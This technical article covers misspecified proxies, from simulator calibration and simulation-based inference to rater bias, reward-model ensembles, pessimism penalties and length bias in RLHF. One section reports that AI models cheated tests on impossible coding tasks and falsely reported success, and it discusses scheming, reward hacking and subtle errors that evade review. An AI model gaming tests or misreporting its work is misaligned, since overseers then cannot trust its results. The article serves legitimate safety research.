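| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is 3 stated uncertainties from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91. The limit also depends on where the analyst took the measurements, although the machine's efficiency doesn't.

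Adding the wrong kind of nuisance parameter can make the estimate worse. Suppose the analyst suspects the meter has an unknown offset and fits βx + ν with no control measurement of ν. With unlimited data spread evenly between x = 0.2 and x = 4, the estimate of β moves from 0.566 to 0.535, further from the truth. The fit also gives a spurious offset of 0.08, because the offset is the only term in the model that can partly account for the curvature.

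The damage is greatest when someone uses the fitted simulator outside the range of the data. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools, but the simulator has the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 measurements from early in the heating, the simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6. The real peak was 12.2, and it came in less than half the predicted time.

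### A term for the unknown error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed putting the unknown difference into the model:

z = ρ·f(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here f is the simulator, θ its unknown parameters and ρ a scale factor, which is fixed at 1 in O'Hagan's example. The *discrepancy* δ is reality minus the simulator, so it is the proxy error ε with its sign reversed. Nobody knows its formula, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a *Gaussian process* prior, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst states roughly how large the discrepancy might be and how quickly it might change with x, then estimates its shape from the data.

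Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tried this on the simple machine. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reports that, with a vague prior centred on zero everywhere, the estimate of β was 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61. These estimates are worse than the plain straight line's and almost the same as those from a free offset, probably because a slowly varying curve can act as an offset. The stated uncertainty was much wider and no longer narrowed around the wrong answer as the data grew, but the true value still lay outside the bulk of the distribution.

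They then added four facts about friction to the prior for the discrepancy. The discrepancy is zero at zero effort, starts out flat, and is falling at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.5. With this prior, the estimates were 0.641 and 0.638, close to 0.65. The improvement came from these facts, and the extra 30 measurements made no visible difference.

Even the vague discrepancy does give good predictions within the range of the data, and they improve with more measurements, because the sum of the line and the discrepancy only has to match the observed curve. More measurements don't help at x = 6 when all the data are below 4. Far from the data, the vague prior returns the discrepancy to zero, so the prediction is just the fitted line.

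Knowing the true parameter would not solve this. At x = 6 the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The best-fitting line predicts 3.4, and the line with the correct efficiency predicts 3.9. The wrong β partly compensates for the missing friction, so correcting β without also getting δ right makes the prediction worse.

### Why more data can't separate the two

Any value of β can reproduce the real machine perfectly if the discrepancy equals the real curve minus βx. At x = 4, an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives the same prediction as an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.17. Unlimited data would reveal the real curve within the range of the measurements, but not how to divide it between the simulator and its error. Statisticians call this a lack of *identifiability*.

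The tau energy scale doesn't have this problem, because its effect on the data has a known form and a separate calibration limits its size. With a free-form discrepancy, the prior has to constrain both the form and the size. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that this prior can keep influencing the parameter estimate no matter how much data the analyst collects.

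Several methods restore identifiability, each by adding an assumption. One defines the "true" parameter as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality. This is reasonable for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning, but for the simple machine it gives 0.566 again. Another requires the discrepancy to have a different pattern from the effect of changing the parameter. This condition is related to the orthogonality that protects estimates from small errors in a nuisance parameter.

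Li and Xiong instead fix the average discrepancy over some chosen region. They tested this on a falling ball, with a simulator that leaves out air resistance and a true gravitational acceleration of 10:

- The closest-fitting simulator has an acceleration of 7.41.
- Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole one-second fall gives 7.76.
- Assuming that it averages zero over the first half-second, when the ball is slower and air resistance matters less, gives 8.94.
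- Supplying the correct average discrepancy gives 10.

So an analyst who knows where the simulator is nearly right can get much closer to the truth, even without knowing what the error looks like elsewhere. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) presents a later version that allows for more complicated discrepancies. This version predicted the behaviour of mirrors for chip-making machines much better than existing methods did, at temperatures far above those in the data. But it too needs the analyst to fix the average discrepancy in advance.

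### Testing for an error outside the list

It would help to know at least that the list is incomplete. D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021), in *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, built a test for this while searching for unknown particles. It compares two explanations of the data. In the first, the expected number of events at each point x is n(x | ν), and the fit profiles over the nuisance parameters ν. The second is

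n(x | ν) · exp(f(x))

where f is a neural network that can raise or lower the prediction anywhere. If the second fits much better than the first, no setting of the listed parameters explains the data.

But an ordinary calibration error also makes the data differ from the nominal simulation, and the network will detect that difference. D'Agnolo and colleagues subtract the part of the improvement that the nuisance parameters alone can supply. In simulated datasets with shifted nuisance parameters, the two parts cancelled and the test gave false alarms no more often than expected.

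A positive result doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new particle or a detector fault that nobody listed. A negative result is weak evidence when the listed parameters can compensate for the error. O'Hagan points out that seeing any curvature at all with the simple machine takes a lot of data.

### Neural networks outside their training range

The amortised networks that Elsemüller and colleagues used are one form of *simulation-based inference*. Such networks have the same problem as the straight line, and a second one. If the simulator is wrong, an exact statistical method still finds the parameters that make it best fit the data. A network may not even do that, because the real data can be unlike anything in its training data.

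*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared such networks with a slow but reliable sampling method. The two methods gave nearly identical answers when the simulator was correct and disagreed considerably when it was wrong. The answers got gradually worse as the gap between simulator and reality widened. Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) studied several kinds of misspecification and also found severe errors, and none of the remedies they tried prevented failure in every case.

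Suppose, for example, that a simulator draws 100 numbers with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the network receives the average and variance of each sample. In simulated samples, the variance is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the real variance is 2, the sample variance will be about 7 standard deviations above its typical value in training. Under the simulator's assumptions, the network should ignore the variance and use the average, but it was not trained to do so.

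Ward and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022 that works like a discrepancy term for the summaries:

1. Train one network to infer the parameters from the summaries, and another to learn which summaries the simulator tends to produce.
2. Assume that each real summary is a simulated one plus an error, which is usually tiny but occasionally large.
3. Given the real summaries, draw plausible error-free versions of them.
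4. Feed these to the first network and average its answers.

In the example, step 3 would replace the variance of 2 with a value near 1 and leave the average unchanged. The method also shows which summaries needed a large correction, so the modeller knows where to look for the fault. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) also detects and corrects the misfit, and it trains the network in several rounds that concentrate on the relevant parameter values.

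The repair is still incomplete. The uncertainty in the mean is 0.10 with a variance of 1, but 0.14 with the real variance of 2. If the method leaves the average untouched and treats the variance as a bad measurement, its 68% interval is too narrow and contains the true mean only 52% of the time.

Ward and colleagues also supplied more realistic tests, which later researchers have reused. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) describes two of them. In one, the simulated epidemic has no weekend reporting delay, while in the "real" data 5% of Saturday and Sunday infections are counted on Monday instead. In the other, the simulated tumour has living cells throughout, while the "real" one has lost cells at its core. No setting of the simulator would produce the effects of these errors, which makes them good cases for this kind of method.

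An error that leaves no such sign is much harder to deal with. If a faulty instrument adds 0.5 to every number in the example, the variance stays at 1 and the average looks ordinary. The network's estimate of the mean is then 0.5 too high, and comparing the data's summaries with simulated ones cannot reveal the error.

Only outside information helps here. Wehenkel and colleagues use a small set of real measurements, whose true parameters are known from another method, to learn how real observations correspond to simulated ones. In the example, ten samples with known means would determine the shift of 0.5 to within about 0.03, or 0.045 if the real variance were 2. This works only if new cases resemble those ten. In a 2025 review, Kelly and colleagues sort the remedies into choosing summaries that the error doesn't affect, changing how strongly the data update the prior, and modelling the error.

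### Simulated universes

Cosmologists can conveniently test for this problem because they have families of simulators that disagree. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations of small regions of the universe. Two of its main families, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, both model gravity and gas, but neither can resolve individual stars or black holes, so each uses its own approximation of how these heat and push away the surrounding gas.

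Within each family, the simulations vary the density of matter, its clumpiness and four settings of the recipe. Training on one family therefore averages over these four settings as nuisance parameters. Testing on the other family shows what happens when the real recipe isn't among those modelled, in a case where the right answer is known.

The results depend heavily on the network's input. In 2021, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks on maps of total mass. The networks still recovered the matter density to about 4% and the clumpiness to about 2.5% on simulations from the family left out of training. In a 2022 study, another network estimated the matter density to about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy, such as its mass in stars. It failed on galaxies from the other family.

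Most of the mass is dark matter, which responds to gravity, and both families compute gravity in much the same way. A galaxy's stars and gas depend far more on the recipe. The single-galaxy network worked across every variation in its training data, but this was no guide to how well it would work on a different recipe. The same was true of the classifier trained on two jet simulators and tested on a third.

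A network that passes the test may still fail on the real sky, because switching between the two families won't expose an error they share.

### When all the raters make the same mistake

Human judgement is a proxy with the same weakness. People who rate a language model's answers have some well-known biases that a designer can try to correct for, but they certainly have others that nobody has identified.

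*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and "moral blind spots" among the ways that raters introduce systematic error into training. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle determine, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters. The problem is how to train such a model to produce outputs that really are good.

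The obvious idea is to ask more people. Write rater i's score as

score = T + b + eᵢ

where T is the true quality, b is an error that all the raters share and eᵢ is that rater's own. Averaging over more raters shrinks the individual errors but leaves b untouched, like the calibration error in the earlier weighing example.

With yes-or-no votes, pooling can actually strengthen a shared error. Suppose each rater accepts a correct answer 70% of the time and a plainly wrong one 30% of the time, but also accepts a persuasive wrong answer 70% of the time. If 11 raters vote independently and the majority decides:

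| Answer | One rater accepts | Majority of 11 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 92% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 8% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 70% | 92% |

The panel is much better at rejecting plain mistakes, so it looks like a great improvement in an audit where nearly all the mistakes are plain. But a persuasive mistake still gets the same reward as a correct answer, and now gets it more reliably. Training on the panel's votes therefore pushes a policy even more strongly to turn its plain mistakes into persuasive ones.

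AISI treats pooling as an open question, along with giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters discuss their judgements first and giving them more time. Weighting by confidence should help if people feel less sure when they are wrong, but a persuasive mistake may make them feel more sure, and the weighting would then do harm. Discussion might let one person who has spotted the flaw convince the others, which a vote can't do. But in earlier experiments with people, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

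Ratings alone can't show how large the shared error b is, because a high score could come from high quality or from a large b. Telling them apart requires cases where someone knows the answer independently, and these are scarce on tasks where the model knows more than its raters.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The problem becomes more serious if the output people have to judge is research into whether AI systems are safe. Some developers hope to hand much of this research to AI systems as those systems improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work.

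Their argument concerns what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging how well a laboratory honesty test predicts a model's behaviour outside the laboratory. Training on human approval rewards any mistake reviewers overlook, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

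This can happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of careless errors and 20% of subtle ones, and 95% of a model's errors are careless at first. An audit before training would find that reviewers catch 86% of errors. Now suppose that in each round of training, each kind of error persists in proportion to how often reviewers miss it. After three rounds, 96% of the remaining errors are subtle, and reviewers catch less than a quarter of all remaining errors.

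The same selection also removes errors. If reviewers always accept correct work, the odds that an output is wrong fall by 97% over those three rounds. So whether training on approval helps or hurts overall depends on how often the model gets the task right to begin with. If it starts out right once in 10,000 attempts, it is still wrong more than 99% of the time after three rounds, and its work now passes review. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks that the model rarely gets right.

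They give several other reasons why AI-written research could be harder to check than human research. The errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers don't know to look for them. For example, a system might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. There will also be more research to check, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

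Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or not, and ten papers each double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, the papers would have reached the same conclusions about any model. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and it would stay there even after a thousand more papers that rely on the theory.

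Human research has shared assumptions and blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and point out that repeated experiments led physicists to abandon the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves. They think safety research can't rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument probably depends most on this point, since researchers can still learn from early mistakes if they show up in weaker systems, where they do little harm.

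The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment measuring how errors become concentrated. The evidence it cites on current models shows only that they behave worse when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People caught these errors, so they aren't yet the kind that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

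One solution they consider is to train a model on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. This is extrapolation, like predicting the machine's output at x = 6 from data below 4, and nobody can measure how well it works without a way to judge the harder task. They suggest building test cases where the truth is known, using tasks that an expert can judge but the raters can't, and research questions whose answers scientists found only after the model's training data ended.

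## Does pessimism about an uncertain reward help?

A designer who can't list everything wrong with a reward may still know where it is least reliable. The designer can then apply *pessimism*, which means scoring an output below its estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Training then does less to reinforce outputs whose high scores are probably mistakes.

### The written reward as evidence

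*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. When the robot later meets lava, her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

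*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's written reward w̃ as evidence about her intended reward w. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour on the training map:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(b · V(w̃, w))

Here V(w̃, w) is the average intended reward that a robot earns on the training map when it optimises w̃, and b measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over w. Nothing on the training map depends on the value of lava, so the robot is as uncertain about that value as it was before it saw her reward.

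The robot must then account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a lava cell could be worth +10, 0 or −10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves four steps, each with a reward of −1. On average the shortcut is 4 points better than the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. In the worst case the shortcut is 6 points worse, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

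Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. If the designer sets the reward for standing still to zero under every possible reward function, the robot moves only when moving is better than standing still under every one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the robot's average behaviour on the training map worked best.

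The tests used grid maps where 5% of the cells were lava. A robot using the method entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, by going to a target that both sensors recognised. The task was harder when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that was trained on dirt, grass and target and sometimes labelled lava as target.

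The method can fail if the robot's set of possible rewards doesn't include the intended one, which is misspecification again. It also assumes that Alice's errors are independent, so it doesn't account for a designer who makes the same kind of mistake every time.

### Two effective rewards

Training a language model requires a single reward number for each output, so that number has to account for any uncertainty about the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), derive two ways to do this, which have opposite effects.

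Suppose the reward r for an output has mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the KL-regularised optimum, the output's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). The first method marginalises by averaging this factor over the possible values of r, and then finds the certain reward that would give the same factor:

β · log E[exp(r/β)] = μ + σ²/2β

The right-hand side holds when r is Gaussian. The uncertainty adds a bonus because the exponential rises more for a high reward than it falls for an equally low one. At β = 0.5, a reward equally likely to be +1 or −1 gives factors of 7.39 and 0.14, which average 3.76. A certain reward of 0 gives a factor of 1. Maximising the expected reward minus the KL penalty would give no bonus, because the expected reward depends only on μ.

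The second method imagines an adversary who can make the reward worse:

1. The adversary replaces the believed distribution of r with a less favourable one, and pays β times the KL divergence between the two.
2. Its best choice is to multiply the original distribution by exp(−r/β) and rescale. For a Gaussian, this lowers the mean by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged.
3. The KL divergence for this shift is σ²/2β², so the adversary pays σ²/2β.
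4. Adding the lowered mean and the payment gives μ − σ²/2β.

For any distribution, the result is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], the first formula with two signs changed.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy gives two answers equal probability. Answer A has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and answer B has a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | How often the policy gives A |
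|---|---|---|---|
| Average the factors | 3 | 1.54 | 95% |
| Use the mean | 2 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Assume an adversary | 1 | 1.46 | 28% |

Designers often estimate the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that each score the same output. The expectation in the robust formula then becomes an average over the members. As β grows, the adversary can change less, and the formula approaches the ensemble's mean. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The first two terms of the formula's expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Researchers had already been using these three rules.

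Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Robust formula | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

At β = 0.2, the variance rule gives a score lower than any ensemble member's, which the ensemble's scores can't justify. The variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

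Hahami and colleagues suggest also using the policy's KL weight as β in the robust formula, but acknowledge that the two can differ. Using the same value for both can cause extreme pessimism. With β = 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, the penalty would be 12.5 times the variance. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

### What ensembles achieved

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules experimentally. They used a large reward model as the target and trained five much smaller ones on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters.

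One test used *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With those labels, the plain average eventually selected worse answers as n grew, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced this decline without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

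The members of these ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but their scores for the outputs of optimised policies differed, especially between models from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with one whose members came from different runs.

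Those two ensemble results come from plain averaging. Taking the minimum generally did worse, though the differences between rules were small and the more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models. Much of the benefit of ensembles therefore comes from averaging out individual errors rather than from pessimism. Ensembles also use extra memory and computation, so some later methods, such as the one in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), are designed to measure uncertainty with less of both.

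### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) leave the estimated reward unchanged and increase the KL penalty for outputs with uncertain rewards. In a toy problem with three possible outputs, the worst output had the most uncertain reward. An ordinary policy did worse than random choice in 39% of trials, and theirs did in 0.15%.

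They then trained 80 language models with each method in several settings, and the results varied less with the uncertainty-aware penalty. However, in most of these settings a language model gave a range of scores for each text, and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range. This definition made the reward correct on average, which is the most favourable case for the penalty.

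Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. They repeatedly use it to select the best of several answers, then train it to score the selected answers lower relative to reference answers while still fitting the human preference data. Best-of-n summaries selected with the original reward model beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the pessimistic one. Reinforcement learning against the pessimistic model also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from its starting point. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose outputs are well represented in the preference data.

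In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar an answer is instead of how much reward models disagree about it. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the small network trained only on school-level word problems.

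| Selection rule | School word problems | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at the best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, but on the two harder ones the results were better without the reward model. With no reward to be pessimistic about, the method chooses the most typical answer, which works if typical answers are correct more often than the ones the reward model scores highest.

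### When every member makes the same mistake

Averaging over reward models, like averaging over human raters, leaves a shared error in place. An ensemble's variance doesn't reveal that error either, because it measures only disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's error as c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is that judge's own. With k judges and independent errors,

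expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

The common error c doesn't appear in this formula at all, so the judges can agree closely and all be wrong.

A better formula can't solve this, because neither reward-model scores nor human ratings show how much of a high score is shared error. Finding that out requires outside evidence about quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in their ensembles shared several errors, even when the models had been pretrained separately. In their assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of answers did. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same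 wrong direction when they are far from the training data.

Pessimism can even favour answers that benefit from a bias the judges share. Suppose a good answer has an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, because the judges disagree about an unusual argument. A padded answer deserves 0.8 but gets about 1.2 from nearly every judge, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The good answer ranks higher on the plain average. At β = 0.5, the pessimistic scores are 1.01 for the good answer and 1.19 for the padded one, so the padded answer ranks higher.

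A penalty for unfamiliar answers doesn't depend on disagreement, so it could catch some of these errors. It would probably miss the lists, though. The policy writes them unusually often, but a single list isn't unusual when 8% of the training answers contain one.

Afrin and Shihab had judges choose among 32 answers that a small model had written to each of 120 word problems. The average of five judges picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each reached 10.8%. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. No rule was clearly better than the plain average, although five judges beat a single judge by 2.8 percentage points on average. The small model rarely answered correctly, so this test could easily miss modest differences. In a separate audit, they estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

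### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can also be cautious by limiting how far the policy moves from a reference policy, which doesn't require estimating the uncertainty of each output. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how much this protects the target when the designer knows only the correlation between proxy and target.

An *r-correlated proxy* is a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above 0, over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

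The derivation of the bound uses the proxy reward P and the true reward T, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

1. Because their correlation is r, we can write P = r·T + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is uncorrelated with T and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Moving to a new policy changes the average of Z by at most √χ². Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the new policy's average of π/π₀, minus 1.
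3. Assuming the worst possible change in Z gives

gain in T ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

This is another form of pessimism, since step 3 assumes that the error Z is as harmful as the divergence allows. Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy gains 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. The true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations if χ² is 4, but it may have fallen if χ² is 9, because the bound is then negative.

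The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A perfect proxy (r = 1) needs no penalty, and at r = 0.5, λ is 0.87 standard deviations. Chi-squared divergence penalises a large increase in a rare output's probability much more than KL divergence does. The Rényi penalty for heavy-tailed errors does the same, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²).

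There may be no policy that achieves a positive bound. For example, a reward model might correlate well with quality only because both are higher on easy questions. The policy can't choose its questions, so that correlation doesn't help it.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues base the penalty on how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, compared with the base policy. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In their insulin example, the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy in any single choice, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

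The table shows the true reward in their five environments, where higher is better. For language models, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
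| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every unpenalised policy did much worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in every environment, but for language models its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. The table shows each method with the penalty weight that did best on the true reward, so a designer who can't observe the true reward would probably do somewhat worse.

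A reference penalty doesn't rely on disagreement, so it also limits the exploitation of shared biases. But it treats a well-supported improvement and a suspicious one alike if both are equally unusual. Xu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, consider such penalties too conservative for this reason. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, applies the KL penalty selectively, depending on how uncertain the reward is. The results of Coste and colleagues also support combining the two approaches, since the ensemble let them use a KL weight 20 times smaller.

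### The cost when the proxy is right

Whether the pessimistic choice of B over A in the earlier example was right depends on what the means represent. If 2 and 1.5 are the best estimates given all the evidence, then A is better by 0.5 on average, and B is better only 31% of the time. Choosing B lowers the risk of a very bad outcome but also lowers the average.

If 2 and 1.5 are raw scores, they need correcting first, because a very high score is often partly luck. Suppose the true quality of answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of A's quality is then 1.0, because the noise in its score also has standard deviation 1, and the best estimate of B's is 1.44. B is therefore better on average, and the pessimistic scores of 1 and 1.46 are almost exactly right. Pessimism can improve average quality when it corrects scores that are too high, but applying it to already corrected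 scores lowers average quality in exchange for safety.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary policy may do better when the reward model is accurate. Overestimating the uncertainty makes this trade-off worse. Because the penalty is proportional to σ², a designer who overestimates σ by a factor of two applies four times the intended penalty, and the score of A would fall from 1 to −2.

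Staying close to a reference policy can also limit improvement. In the pandemic environment, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6 points, while training with the chi-squared penalty improved on it by only 1.1. In the insulin environment, the penalty kept 86% of the possible improvement. The amount lost depends on how much good behaviour differs from what the base policy already does.

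Uncertainty that is the same for every output does not change how the variance rule ranks them, because it lowers all the scores equally. But the rule penalizes unfamiliar outputs even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

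## What happens when one known bias is removed from a reward?

Pessimism guards against errors that a designer can't describe precisely. If the designer knows of a particular bias, the obvious step is to remove it from the reward. Researchers have tried this most often with *length bias*, the tendency of reward models to score longer answers higher than their quality deserves. This bias is awkward to remove because longer answers sometimes do contain more useful information.

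### How much of the reward is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the model's reward before and after training within each bin. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

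They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. But that preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers and won only 48% of the time.

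Part of the length bias comes from the data, where the preferred answer is slightly more often the longer one. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data to remove this tendency, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned very little apart from length.

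### Ways to reduce it

The simplest remedy for length bias is a penalty that grows with length. Singhal and colleagues used one to cut conversational answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the penalised model to the unpenalised one only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a much better result with group relative reward rescaling. Qwen3-8B's score on a chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, the average reached 2,343 tokens.

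Another approach, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), removes the effect of length without retraining by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracting it from every score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved results on a standard reward-model test by an average of 2.93 points across 33 models. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it also removes any credit that long answers deserve.

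*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then uses its predictions to remove length bias from the reward model. Training alternates between the two networks. In all seven reported settings, the length-adjusted win rate rose and answers became shorter.

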